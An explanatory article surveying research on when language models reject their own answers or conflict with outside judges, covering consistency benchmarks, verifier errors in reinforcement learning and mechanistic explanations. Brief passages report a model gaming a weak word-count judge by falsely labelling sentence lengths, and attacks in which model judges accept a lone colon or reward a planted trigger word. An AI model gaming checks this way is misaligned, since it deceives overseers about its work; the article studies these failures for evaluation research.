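# When a model's view of its own answer conflicts with a judge's verdict

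## What counts as a conflict between a model and its judge?

A language model can write an answer and then call it wrong when asked to check it. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example from September 2023. OpenAI's ChatGPT answered "15" to "what is 7+8?", but answered "False" to "7+8=15, True or False".

The self-assessment of the model that wrote an answer (the producing model) is what its output states or implies about whether the answer is right. This self-assessment can also conflict with the verdict of an outside judge, which may be a separate model, a test suite, an answer key or a person. The producing model may treat an answer as right when the judge rejects it, or identify a fault the judge missed. These conflicts matter in practice because AI systems now produce far more work than experts can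 check. A conflict is an easily obtained sign that something is wrong with the answer, the self-assessment or the judge, though it does not show which.

### One model, two queries

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model answers "what is 7+8?" by continuing that question. It checks the answer by continuing a different text containing the sum, the proposed answer and a request for "True" or "False". Both runs use the same weights (the numbers fixed by training), but no step in the computation compares the second output with the first.

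Li and colleagues call the request for an answer a generator query and the request to check it a validator query. Generator-validator consistency is how often a model's verdict on its own answer fits that answer. In their tests, even GPT-4 was well short of perfectly consistent.

*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) represents the two modes as probabilities. The generator, p_G(y | x), is the probability that the model produces answer y to question x. The validator, p_V(v = 1 | x, y), is the probability the model assigns to y being valid when given both the question and the answer. The generator has to split its probability among all the correct answers, while the validator can give each of them a high probability. For example, there are eight prime numbers below 20, so a model that knows them all might produce 13 only a tenth of the time when asked for one, yet rate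 13 as almost certainly valid when asked to check it. A low probability of producing an answer therefore doesn't mean that the model would reject it.

Under the paper's ideal of consistency, the generator gives positive probability to exactly those answers the validator accepts. Real models almost inevitably fall short of this because they give some probability to nearly any string of tokens. A model can therefore sample a poor answer by chance, and the validator may be right to reject it.

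*UQ* (2025), which tests models on unsolved questions, found that models' ability to validate answers to hard questions grew faster than their ability to produce them. The models were validating other models' answers, so this is only indirect evidence about self-checking. OpenAI's o3 also validated answers better than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini was better at producing them.

Models much newer than the ChatGPT of 2023 still contradict themselves. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one test, they asked a model to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the correct choice, and then to solve the rewritten question. A model could answer the original correctly, produce a sound rewrite and still fail to pick "none of the above". Mancoridis and Hitzig conclude that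 whenever a model reviews its own work and flags a fault, the fault may be real, or the model may be applying a criterion it didn't use when it wrote the answer.

### Forms of self-assessment

The simplest way for a model to give its view of its own answer is to label it true or false. A probability gives more information, because whoever uses it can choose the cut-off. With a cut-off of 50%, an answer that a model gives a 55% chance of being right and one that it gives a 99% chance both count as "True", but if a judge rejects both, the conflict is much stronger at 99%.

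A written report can describe what is wrong with an answer, which gives a reader something more specific to check than a bare "False". In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a mathematical proof and then an analysis of it. The analysis summarises any faults and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic is sound but there are minor errors or omitted details, and 0 if there is a fatal flaw. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes models that OpenAI has trained to write what it calls confessions. In a confession, the model lists the objectives that a good answer should have met, assesses, with reasons, whether its answer met each one, and ends with the uncertainties and judgement calls that came up.

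A model can also assess its own answer by comparing it with another model's and choosing the better one. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) looked at pairs in which the model's own answer was wrong and the alternative was right. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, preferred its own wrong answer in 86% of such cases. The choice is only relative, though, so a model can prefer its own answer without judging it correct.

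Some self-assessments are implied. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. It tells models to verify their answer and submit it once they are confident. A submission therefore counts as a weak "True", unless the model had to submit because it had used up its allowance of text.

### Kinds of judge

An answer key is a list of reference answers, and a program must compare each response with it. The program finds the final answer in the response, puts it in a standard form and tests whether it equals the reference. Any of these steps can fail. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic judges, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that "1/2" and "0.5" are equal, but a program that compares strings may treat them as different. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a checker that lost the exponent when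 it read "a²", so it judged a different answer from the one the model gave. The key can also be wrong. Expert mathematicians wrote FrontierMath, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

A test suite judges an answer by running it. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks drawn from real bug reports, a model's code passes only if every test passes, and the model never sees the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions. Code that solves the problem under any other name crashes on import, and the suite marks it as a failure. Tests can also pass broken code if they leave out the inputs on which it breaks.

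A proof checker is similar to a test suite but stricter. Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs in which a computer verifies every step, and Epoch AI notes that a proof that passes is sound as long as someone has stated the problem correctly in Lean. The checker verifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not capture the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes an audit that found many flawed statements in published benchmarks.

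When the judge is another model, it may or may not have a reference answer. If it has a correct one, it has information the producing model lacked. Without a reference, it is answering much the same validator query that the producing model could answer about its own output, so its verdict carries extra weight only if it is better at checking or makes different mistakes. Model judges can also fail in ways no person would. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack in which model judges approved a response consisting of a single colon.

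Other judges ultimately defer to human experts, but human experts also face borderline cases. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes a grading session for First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set research-level problems for AI systems. The organisers counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to patch, the standard that journals call "accept with minor revisions". Some answers were borderline by that standard, so the best system scored "six or seven" out of ten.

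### Three conflicts

One kind of conflict occurs when a model rejects its own answer. Researchers can count these conflicts without using an outside judge or knowing the correct answers. If the question has a definite answer, either the model's answer or its rejection must be wrong. In the 7+8 example, the rejection was wrong.

A model and its judge conflict when the model stands by an answer that the judge rejects. Shao and colleagues saw this when they asked a model to write a proof and assess it in one go. The model tended to claim that the proof was correct even where a separately trained judge easily found flaws. The judge was right there, but the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a case where the judge was wrong. In January 2026 Epoch found a fault in its grading of one problem, regraded the old submissions, and found that five configurations of OpenAI's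 GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 models had been right.

One kind of conflict occurs when a model admits a fault in an answer that the judge passes. Barak and colleagues trained a model on writing tasks with strict word counts, using a weaker model as the judge. One task called for a letter from a chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its actual length. The judge was bad at counting and became worse at catching such failures as training went on. In its confession, the model marked the word-count objective "did not comply" and wrote that the opening sentence did not seem to have 12 words.

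On a plain right-or-wrong question, if a model's self-assessment contradicts the judge's verdict, exactly one of them is correct. When the self-assessment is a written report, both can be defensible, since the model may point to a real flaw in a proof whose result stands while the judge passes the proof. Studies of conflicts also miss cases where the producing model and the judge make the same mistake, because the two agree. A critic, which is a model that points to specific faults for a judge to weigh, can sometimes expose such a case. Some procedures also let the producing model argue its side, either against a second model (debate) or without an opponent (consultancy).

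### False rejection and false acceptance

A verdict can be wrong in two directions, and the same names serve for an outside judge and for a model checking itself.

| | The answer is correct | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict "correct" | true acceptance | false acceptance |
| Verdict "wrong" | false rejection | true rejection |

ChatGPT's "False" to 7+8=15 was a false rejection, and so was the failing mark for working code that lacked a function named `get_annotation`. The judge that passed miscounted sentences made false acceptances. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, programs that match answers against a key mostly make false rejections, while language-model judges mostly make false acceptances. Both have exceptions, which depend on what the judge checks and who built it.

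The false-rejection rate is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, and the false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. An expert looking at a rejected answer wants to know the share of rejections that are mistaken, which also depends on how good the producing model is. Suppose a judge errs 10% of the time in each direction and sees 1,000 answers. If 500 are correct, it rejects 50 of those and 450 of the wrong ones, so one in ten of its rejections is mistaken. If 900 are correct, the same judge rejects 90 of those and 90 of the wrong ones, so half of its rejections are mistaken.

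What counts as correct depends on how one chooses to define the task. Suppose a judge accepts an answer that has the right number but reached it by bad reasoning. This is a true acceptance if the task is to get the right number, but a false acceptance if the task is to reason validly.

### Verdicts as training rewards

Verdicts also shape the next model. In reinforcement learning with automatic checks, now a standard way to train models in mathematics and code, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the judge scores each answer 1 if it accepts it and 0 if it rejects it. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive results more likely and answers with negative results less likely. If the judge accepts two answers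 out of eight, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted answer gets about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. If one of the two accepted answers is wrong, it gets the same +1.7 as the right one.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that random mistakes by the judge mostly slow learning down, while false acceptances that the model can learn to trigger may wreck it. They cite an experiment by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic tasks, in which a judge that wrongly rewarded answers with the trigger "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that the training record, which holds the problems, the answers and the judge's verdicts, would look the same whether every accepted answer was right or many were wrong. No program that reads only the record can tell the two situations apart. Doing so requires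 true labels for at least some of the accepted answers.

The person checking an answer is often an expert, and expert review is slow. The First Proof graders spent two days together on AI answers to ten problems, which was fast, since review of a typical proof takes half a year or more. When OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, at least six engineers independently reviewed each one, for a total of more than 800 reviews, and a further team then re-checked the issues they had flagged. AI output grows much faster than experts can review it. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's release in October 2026 of results on 372 open mathematical problems, of which 42% came with a complete proof in Lean. More than 200 had no such proof, and even for the rest a person has to compare the formal statement with the original problem.

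Shao and colleagues ran into the same limit when training their proof judge, because labelling by hand took longer as the problems got harder and the errors subtler. They switched to automatic labels built from many independent checks of each proof. When those checks reported faults but could not confirm them, the researchers discarded the proof or sent it to a human expert.

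## How often does a model reject its own answer?

One way to measure this is to have a model answer many questions, show it each answer in a separate query, ask "Is this correct?" and count how often it answers "no". But a model that always answers "yes" gets a perfect score, because it never rejects an answer. Li and colleagues therefore designed tests in which a model that always gives the same verdict scores 50%.

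### Making the right verdict unpredictable

In some of these tests, the model is randomly assigned to write a correct or an incorrect answer, then judges whether its answer is correct. Let r be 1 if the request was for a correct answer and −1 if it was for an incorrect one, and let v be 1 if the verdict is "True" and −1 if it is "False". The model is consistent when v = r. In the other tests, the model chooses between two options, A and B, only one of which matches what it was asked to write. The options appear in random order, so a model that always picks A is right half the time.

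These designs widen what counts as an inconsistency. In one example, the model was asked to describe the benefits of the Second Amendment (the US constitutional right to bear arms) while writing as an advocate of gun control. It wrote "The right to bear arms is critical". When asked who was more likely to have written this, it chose an advocate of the Second Amendment over an advocate of gun control. That verdict was sensible, because the text did not fit the assigned role. A low score can therefore mean that a model rejects good answers or that it often fails to write what the prompt asks for.

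Li and colleagues ran six tasks in June 2023. The table gives the percentage of consistent pairs for two OpenAI models and for Alpaca-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters.

| Task | What the model writes | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Right and wrong answers to sums with numbers of up to five digits | 67.7 | 75.6 | 53.9 |
| Plan arithmetic | A change to one number in 4×19 + 3×11 that makes the total 52, or one that doesn't | 66.0 | 62.0 | 50.2 |
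| Prompt prioritisation | A text that fits an assigned persona even when the task conflicts with it | 79.6 | 52.0 | 49.0 |
| Question answering | A right and a misleading answer to a trivia question | 89.6 | 95.3 | 79.9 |
| Style transfer | A rewrite of a sentence in a given style, such as humorous | 92.6 | 94.3 | 74.6 |
| Harmful questions | A harmless or a harmful reply to a dangerous question | – | – | 51.6 |
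| Average | | 79.1 | 75.8 | 59.9 |

Guessing would score about 50% on every task, so Alpaca was close to chance on four of the six. GPT-4 was close to chance on prompt prioritisation, which is why its average is below the weaker GPT-3.5's. The OpenAI models have no score for harmful questions because they gave the same stock reply every time. Alpaca averages 61.5% on the five tasks that all three models share.

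### Training a model to agree with itself

The same tests can produce training data. Li and colleagues had Alpaca-30B write answers and judge them, then trained it on only the answer-verdict pairs that agreed. They then repeated the process with the newly trained model. This method, which they call consistency fine-tuning, doesn't require anyone to know the correct answers. It raised Alpaca's consistency from 60% to 93%, the quality of its answers by 16% and the accuracy of its verdicts by 6.3%. Training on all the pairs didn't make the model more consistent.

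The method probably works because agreement is some evidence of correctness. On the trivia questions, answers in consistent pairs scored 10% higher against the reference answers than those in inconsistent pairs. But a model can keep becoming more consistent after its accuracy stops improving. On plan arithmetic, Alpaca's consistency rose from 82% after the first round of training to 97% after the third, while the share of problems it solved fell from 63% to 48%.

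### Scoring every candidate answer

These tests cover only answers that the model actually writes. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue for a stricter standard: across all candidate answers, the more likely a model is to produce an answer, the more confidently it should accept it. The wider coverage matters because models often judge text that they would have been unlikely to write.

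Google's Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, doesn't always accept the answers it is most likely to generate, or generate the ones it accepts. Its most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of" is "fruit", but it answers "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. It accepts that poodles are mammals, but gives "mammal" a fairly low probability as a continuation of "A poodle is a kind of".

Rodriguez and colleagues measure the gap by giving each pair of a question and a candidate answer two scores, then computing the Pearson correlation between the scores across all pairs. The generator's score is the log-odds of the answer's first token, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the token's probability. The validator's score is the log-odds of "Yes" against "No", log(P("Yes")/P("No")). The correlation is 1 if the two scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation.

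For Gemma-2-2B, the correlation was 0.76 for naming the category a thing belongs to, 0.58 for finding a synonym that fits a sentence, 0.19 for trivia and 0.06 for predicting the last word of a passage. Part of the difference is probably because the trivia and last-word data contain only correct answers. Including wrong answers raises the correlation if the model can tell right from wrong, because it will tend to score the right answers higher on both measures. On the category task, the correlation among correct answers alone was 0.55.

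Rodriguez and colleagues also tried consistency fine-tuning. On trivia, the share of its own answers that Gemma accepted rose from 80.9% to 99.9%, while the correlation rose only from 0.19 to 0.20. The acceptance rate was a simple count of "yes" verdicts, without the randomisation that Li and colleagues had added, and the data contained only correct answers, so a model that had learned to accept everything would have scored 100%.

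Correlation can also mislead, because it can rise while a model accepts fewer correct answers. RankAlign is also the name of a training method that pushes a model to rank answers in the same order when judging them as when producing them. The method raised the correlation by about 0.32 on average. With one version of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation on trivia rose from 0.19 to 0.65, but the share of correct answers that the model accepted fell from 64% to zero.

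It's also debatable whether the two scores should correlate so closely, since the generator splits its probability among all the correct answers. "Dog" finishes the sentence about poodles more naturally than "mammal", so the low probability of "mammal" doesn't contradict the "Yes", though the olive case is a real contradiction.

### Twelve tests of newer models

The models in these studies are now old or small. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested several larger ones in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They asked a model to write either an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, and then asked it in a separate query whether the text was an example. Their score is twice the mismatch rate, so 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means consistency no better than chance. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03 and GPT-4o scored 0.64, so GPT-4o contradicted itself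 in about a third of cases.

In a 2026 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Mancoridis and Hitzig expanded this into twelve tests. They drew questions from five benchmarks covering general reasoning, medicine, finance and professional work. For each question, the model named a concept that the answer depends on, such as Bayes' rule. It then wrote something that used the concept and, in a separate query, judged or solved what it had written. Ten models produced 491 concepts and 3,951 test instances, or about 33 instances per model on each test.

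There are three families of test:

- Two tests use multiple-choice questions that the model rewrites and then solves. In one, the new answer is "none of the above". In the other, it is the option just before the original answer. If London comes just before Paris in the list, for example, the model could turn a question about the capital of France into one about the capital of England.
- Four tests use rationales. The model writes an answer with reasoning that is correct, wrong or incomplete, as the prompt requires, and then judges whether it did so.
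- Six tests, which Mancoridis and Hitzig call ontological, use examples and properties of a concept. In one failure, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the six-yard line in a soccer stadium as an example and listed its attributes, such as being clearly marked. It then denied that the example had all of them.

Random guessing passes a five-option "none of the above" test 20% of the time and a yes-or-no test 50% of the time. To make the results comparable, Mancoridis and Hitzig convert each consistency rate C into a score, (C − p)/(1 − p), where p is the rate expected from guessing. A score of 0 means chance-level consistency, 1 means perfect consistency, and a negative score is worse than chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "none of the above" for 77% of the questions it had rewritten, so its score is (0.77 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.71. On the same scale, GPT-4's average of 75.8% in 2023 becomes 0.52, and Alpaca's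 59.9% becomes 0.20.

The table shows the averages across the ten models for the yes-or-no tests.

| What the model writes and then judges | Consistency | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer with correct reasoning | 83% | 0.66 |
| A correct answer with wrong reasoning | 79% | 0.58 |
| A wrong answer with wrong reasoning | 90% | 0.79 |
| A correct answer with incomplete reasoning | 46% | −0.08 |
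| A valid example of a concept | 94% | 0.89 |
| An invalid example of a concept | 83% | 0.67 |
| An example and attributes that it has | 89% | 0.78 |
| An example and attributes, at least one of which it lacks | 96% | 0.91 |
| A list of valid examples | 80% | 0.60 |
| A list of properties that a concept has | 89% | 0.77 |

When the prompt asks for something correct, a failure means the model rejected its own output. On average, models rejected 6% of their single examples, 17% of their answers with reasoning and 20% of their lists of examples. Longer outputs contain more that a model can reject, since one bad item is enough to fail a list.

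Models differ widely in ways the averages don't show. On the task of giving a correct answer with wrong reasoning, GPT-4o scored a perfect 1.00 and GPT-5 scored −0.05. On "none of the above", GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.00 on one ontological test but −0.23 and −0.48 on two others. Because each test has so few instances, many of these scores have standard errors between 0.1 and 0.2, so small differences mean little. Scores also depend heavily on which concepts are chosen and how the prompts are worded. GPT-4o had the worst score in the 2025 study but was close to perfect on several of the ontological tests in 2026.

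Individual results are fairly repeatable. When Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 200 instances five times each, on average 92% of the runs for an instance gave its most common outcome. Outcomes in which the model disagreed with itself were a little less stable (88%) than those in which it agreed (93%).

The scores may overstate the models' consistency, though. Mancoridis and Hitzig left out instances where the model couldn't name a suitable concept or got the original multiple-choice question wrong, so harder questions count for less. More seriously, "yes" is the consistent verdict in all ten yes-or-no tests. Even when the model has written an invalid example, the next prompt asks whether the text is an invalid example. A model that always answered "yes" would score 1.00 on all ten, a flaw that Li and colleagues removed by randomising. Adjusting for chance doesn't fix this, because the adjustment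 assumes that a guesser answers "yes" only half the time. The actual scores show that these models don't always answer "yes", but some of the differences between models' scores may come from how readily each one does so. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that separating this tendency from consistency needs more work.

### Consistency and medical mistakes

Mancoridis and Hitzig tested whether, when two models do equally well on ordinary benchmarks, the one that contradicts itself less is safer to use. They used a collection of medical mistakes from *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues, 2025).

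Proniakin and colleagues had AI models play a doctor and a patient, used AI judges to find the doctor's mistakes, and turned each mistake into a short patient message that might provoke it again. In one conversation, the AI doctor told a patient who took ibuprofen that there were no major interactions with the antidepressants it proposed, although the combination can cause gastrointestinal bleeding. Medical experts reviewed 299 of the mistakes and confirmed 215. Twelve models then responded to the confirmed cases, and the share they handled correctly ranged from 13% for Mistral Large to 53% for GPT-5.2. The experts had checked the mistakes and the patient messages, but an AI judge decided whether each model repeated the mistake.

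Mancoridis and Hitzig grouped the mistakes under 49 medical concepts, such as triage and bleeding risk. A mistake that involved several concepts counted as a fraction of a mistake under each. For every pair of a model and a concept, they calculated the share of mistakes that the model repeated (Y), its adjusted consistency averaged over the twelve tests (C), and its accuracy on medical exam questions about the concept (A). They then fitted the equation

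E[Y] = logit⁻¹(β₀ + β₁A + β₂C),

where logit⁻¹ turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1. The accuracy term is there to stop differences in medical knowledge from passing as an effect of consistency.

More consistent models repeated more mistakes. The estimate of β₂ was 1.116, with p = 0.036 after allowing for correlated errors within each model and each concept. An increase in consistency of 0.21, one standard deviation in these data, multiplies the odds of repeating a mistake by about 1.26. If one model repeated 65% of the mistakes, a model more consistent by that amount would be expected to repeat about 70%. Mancoridis and Hitzig call this the consistency dilemma, since consistency makes a model easier to use in automated work but seems to go with more mistakes.

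This result is tentative for several reasons. It rests on 440 pairs of models and concepts, but the relationship appears only between models, and there were at most ten of those. There were probably nine, since Mancoridis and Hitzig dropped Gemini 3 Pro from this part of the study, and nine models and 49 concepts would give about 440 pairs. Standard errors also tend to be too small with so few groups. When they compared concepts within the same model, the estimate fell to 0.147 and was far from statistically significant (p = 0.66). A model's consistency on a concept therefore doesn't indicate whether it is especially prone to mistakes there, which someone would want to know when deciding which of its answers to check.

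The result also depends on the test of incomplete reasoning. Without it, the estimate drops to 0.617 and is no longer significant (p = 0.236). Mancoridis and Hitzig see a parallel between this test and the medical mistakes, many of which are omissions, such as failing to tell a patient with chest tightness and heart disease when to call for emergency help. Another possible explanation is that a model may give complete reasoning even when asked to leave something out. It would then be right to deny that its reasoning is incomplete, but the test would mark it as inconsistent. If the same model also left fewer warnings out of its medical advice, it would look both less consistent and safer.

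Other differences between the models could produce the same pattern. The control for medical knowledge is weak because average accuracy on the exam questions was already 90%. GPT-4o, the oldest OpenAI model in the study, was highly consistent on several tests but handled only 15% of the medical cases correctly, so the consistency score may partly reflect a model's age or its tendency to answer "yes". Proniakin and colleagues also kept only cases in which GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro made the mistake, which makes those two models look worse relative to the others. The study doesn't establish that making a given model more consistent would make it less safe, but it does give a good reason not to choose a model for medical work on the basis of its consistency.

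### Agreement on wrong answers

A model can agree with itself because it is right both times or because it makes the same mistake twice. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often models repeat their mistakes on questions about medical images. They asked each of six open models, in a fresh query, whether each of its earlier answers was correct. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers.

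At that rate, a model's acceptance of its own answer is weak evidence that the answer is correct. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and it accepts all of the correct ones. If it also accepts 71% of the wrong ones, about 42% of the answers it accepts are wrong. These were fairly small models on a task where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it. Stronger models may do much better, especially in areas such as arithmetic, where checking is easier.

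Jin and colleagues also had each model judge all the other models' wrong answers, without telling it which model had written them. After they adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing each error was, the odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own. The models may have been repeating their original errors rather than showing self-preference. When models retried questions they had answered wrongly, without seeing their earlier answers, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time.

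Asking a model the same question several times has a similar problem. *Too Consistent to Detect*, by Tan, Sun and colleagues, studies self-consistent errors, where a model gives the same wrong answer every time it is sampled. Existing error-detection methods often miss these. Errors that vary between samples become much rarer as models get larger, but self-consistent errors do not, so they may make up a growing share of the mistakes that remain.

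## Why would a model produce an answer it then rejects?

A model may sample a poor answer by chance and then rightly reject it. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) removed that randomness by making Google's Gemma 3 27B always choose the most probable token. The model answered about 7,200 trivia questions and got 75.5% right. When shown its answers and asked whether each was correct, it still rejected 2% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so about five in six of its rejections were right.

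Something other than the token probabilities must drive these rejections. Kumaran and colleagues tested how well different signals predict which wrong answers the model will reject. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a signal correctly picks out the rejected answer from a random pair of wrong answers, one rejected and one accepted. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Token probabilities scored 0.48, and the model's stated confidence scored 0.74. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity just after the end of the answer scored 0.96. The model had therefore computed something new about the finished answer before it reached the request to check it.

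Researchers have several explanations for why a model can produce an answer and later reject it. Some imply that the rejection is good evidence that the answer is wrong, while others suggest that the check is at fault.

### Common wording

"Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct names for the same condition, but a model will mostly write "heart attack" because people use that phrase more often. The probability that a model produces an answer therefore depends on both how likely the answer is to be right and how common its wording is. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* derives a way to separate these two factors for an idealised, rational model.

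Suppose the question asks for a noble gas. The ideal model isn't sure which answers are correct, so it gives a probability to each possible list of correct answers. The validator's probability for an answer y, written p_V(y), is the total probability of the lists that include y.

To produce an answer, the model draws one of these lists at random and picks something from it. Let a be the average probability of picking y from a list that includes it. The probability of producing y is then

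p_G(y) = p_V(y) × a.

Now suppose someone asks the same model for a wrong answer. It draws a list and picks something that isn't on it. Let b be the average probability of picking y when the list leaves y out. The probability of producing y as a wrong answer is

p_G′(y) = (1 − p_V(y)) × b.

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives

p_V(y) / (1 − p_V(y)) = (p_G(y) / p_G′(y)) × r, where r = b/a.

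The left side is the validator's odds that y is correct. This works as long as the model is neither completely certain that y is correct nor completely certain that it is wrong. If an answer's familiarity makes the model equally prone to say it in both situations, r is 1 and familiarity cancels out. Here are some invented numbers with r = 1:

| Answer | Probability when asked for a right answer | Probability when asked for a wrong answer | Validator's odds | Validator's probability |
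|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.40 | 0.01 | 40 | 0.98 |
| Oganesson | 0.004 | 0.0001 | 40 | 0.98 |
| Hydrogen | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The model is a hundred times more likely to say helium than oganesson, but the validator should accept both equally. The model is also five times more likely to say hydrogen than oganesson, even though the validator should reject hydrogen. A model can therefore produce a familiar wrong answer and then reject it, even when the validator is working correctly. When this causes a conflict, the rejection is more trustworthy than the answer.

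Nobody can measure r directly, and the paper assumes that it is close to 1. It may be far from 1 when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones. For example, if the question asks for a noble gas, 7 of the 118 chemical elements are right answers and 111 are wrong. A model that knew which were which and chose evenly would give each right answer one time in 7 when asked for a right answer, and each wrong answer one time in 111 when asked for a wrong one. That would make r about 0.06 and reduce odds of 40 to 2.5. The answers would still rank in the same order, because r would be about the same for every element. The formula is therefore safer for ranking several answers to one question than for predicting how confidently a model should accept any one of them. Real models also lack a single coherent set of beliefs, and they get little practice in training at producing wrong answers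 on request.

The effect is larger for long answers. IFEval is a set of prompts with requirements that a program can check. One prompt asks for an email saying that some boots are warm but a little uncomfortable, with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. A short email with only a few placeholders got a high generator score, although the validator correctly rejected it. An email that followed the instructions got a lower generator score. The generator score is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, so each extra token lowers it. This favors short, generic text that stays close to the wording of the prompt.

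For a set of candidate emails, Gemma-2-9B's raw generator score separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Subtracting the log-probability that the model gives to the same email without any prompt, an easily computed approximation of log p_G′, raised the AUROC to 0.85 without any training. Across all the IFEval prompts in the test, the same correction raised it from 0.58 to 0.81. Length and common wording therefore probably caused some of the inconsistency that earlier studies measured by comparing raw scores. On Python problems, however, correcting with this approximation lowered the correlation between generator and validator scores from 0.34 to 0.22.

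The paper also introduces a training method called FLORA, which uses the validator to improve the generator. FLORA takes two answers to the same prompt, y⁺ and y⁻, where the validator clearly prefers y⁺, and minimises

−log σ(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)), with s(y) = log p_G(y) − log p_G′(y).

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so the loss is small when the preferred answer has a much higher corrected score. When true labels are available, FLORA also trains the generator on correct answers and the validator on correct verdicts. It leaves out labelled answers that the validator ranked in the wrong order.

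On Python problems, FLORA raised the correlation between the two scores for Gemma-4-31B from 0.22 to 0.76, while the best earlier method reached 0.49. The validator's accuracy also rose, from 71% to 88%, so the higher correlation didn't come from making the validator worse. On naming members of a category, FLORA did about as well as RankAlign, and validator accuracy fell by up to three percentage points.

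Some of these gains come from the labels. With a smaller Qwen model, ordinary training on labelled Python answers gave a generator AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.89 for FLORA. The experiments measured how models rank a fixed set of answers, so they don't show whether FLORA makes a model write better answers. The researchers chose tasks on which the validator was stronger than the generator. Where the validator is weaker, aligning the generator with it could spread the validator's mistakes.

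### Checking and computing in different layers

Models can be worse at checking simple arithmetic than at doing it. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models short word problems with worked solutions and asked whether each solution was valid. Some solutions had a wrong sum but the right conclusion ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples."), and others had the right sum but a wrong conclusion. The best model judged almost 99% of these cases correctly, and the worst about 60%.

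To see how the models did this, Bertolazzi and colleagues examined their internal structure. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small network that processes the result. The researchers ran each model on a solution with an error and on a matching solution without one. They then used edge attribution patching, which estimates how much replacing the signal along a single internal connection with the signal from the other run would change the verdict. Fewer than 0.1% of the connections were enough to reproduce the verdicts.

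Many of these connections involve what Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads, attention heads in the lower and middle layers that respond strongly when the digits of the sum match those of the conclusion. These heads can detect that 16 and 13 differ, but they don't compute 5 + 8. The models should therefore fail when the same wrong number appears in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples," and they did. Qwen-2.5-1.5B got only 12% of these cases right and usually called the wrong solution valid, although all four models always predicted the correct result when they had to complete the sum themselves.

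The model seems to compute the correct result too late for the check. The researchers trained a simple classifier to read the result from the model's internal activity, and it succeeded only in the higher layers. Signals within one run of the model move only upwards, so a head in a middle layer can't use a result that appears above it. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this by copying activity from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B into layer 1. The model's accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points.

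In these cases the model's own calculation is more reliable than its verdict, so asking it to solve the problem again would be a better test than asking whether the solution is valid. A model that writes out its working before giving a verdict can avoid this error, because each token it writes becomes input to the bottom layer. The explanation therefore fits one-word verdicts better than the long reasoning of current models. It also explains false acceptances better than false rejections. A check that only compares digits might reject a correct answer written in another form, but the study didn't test this.

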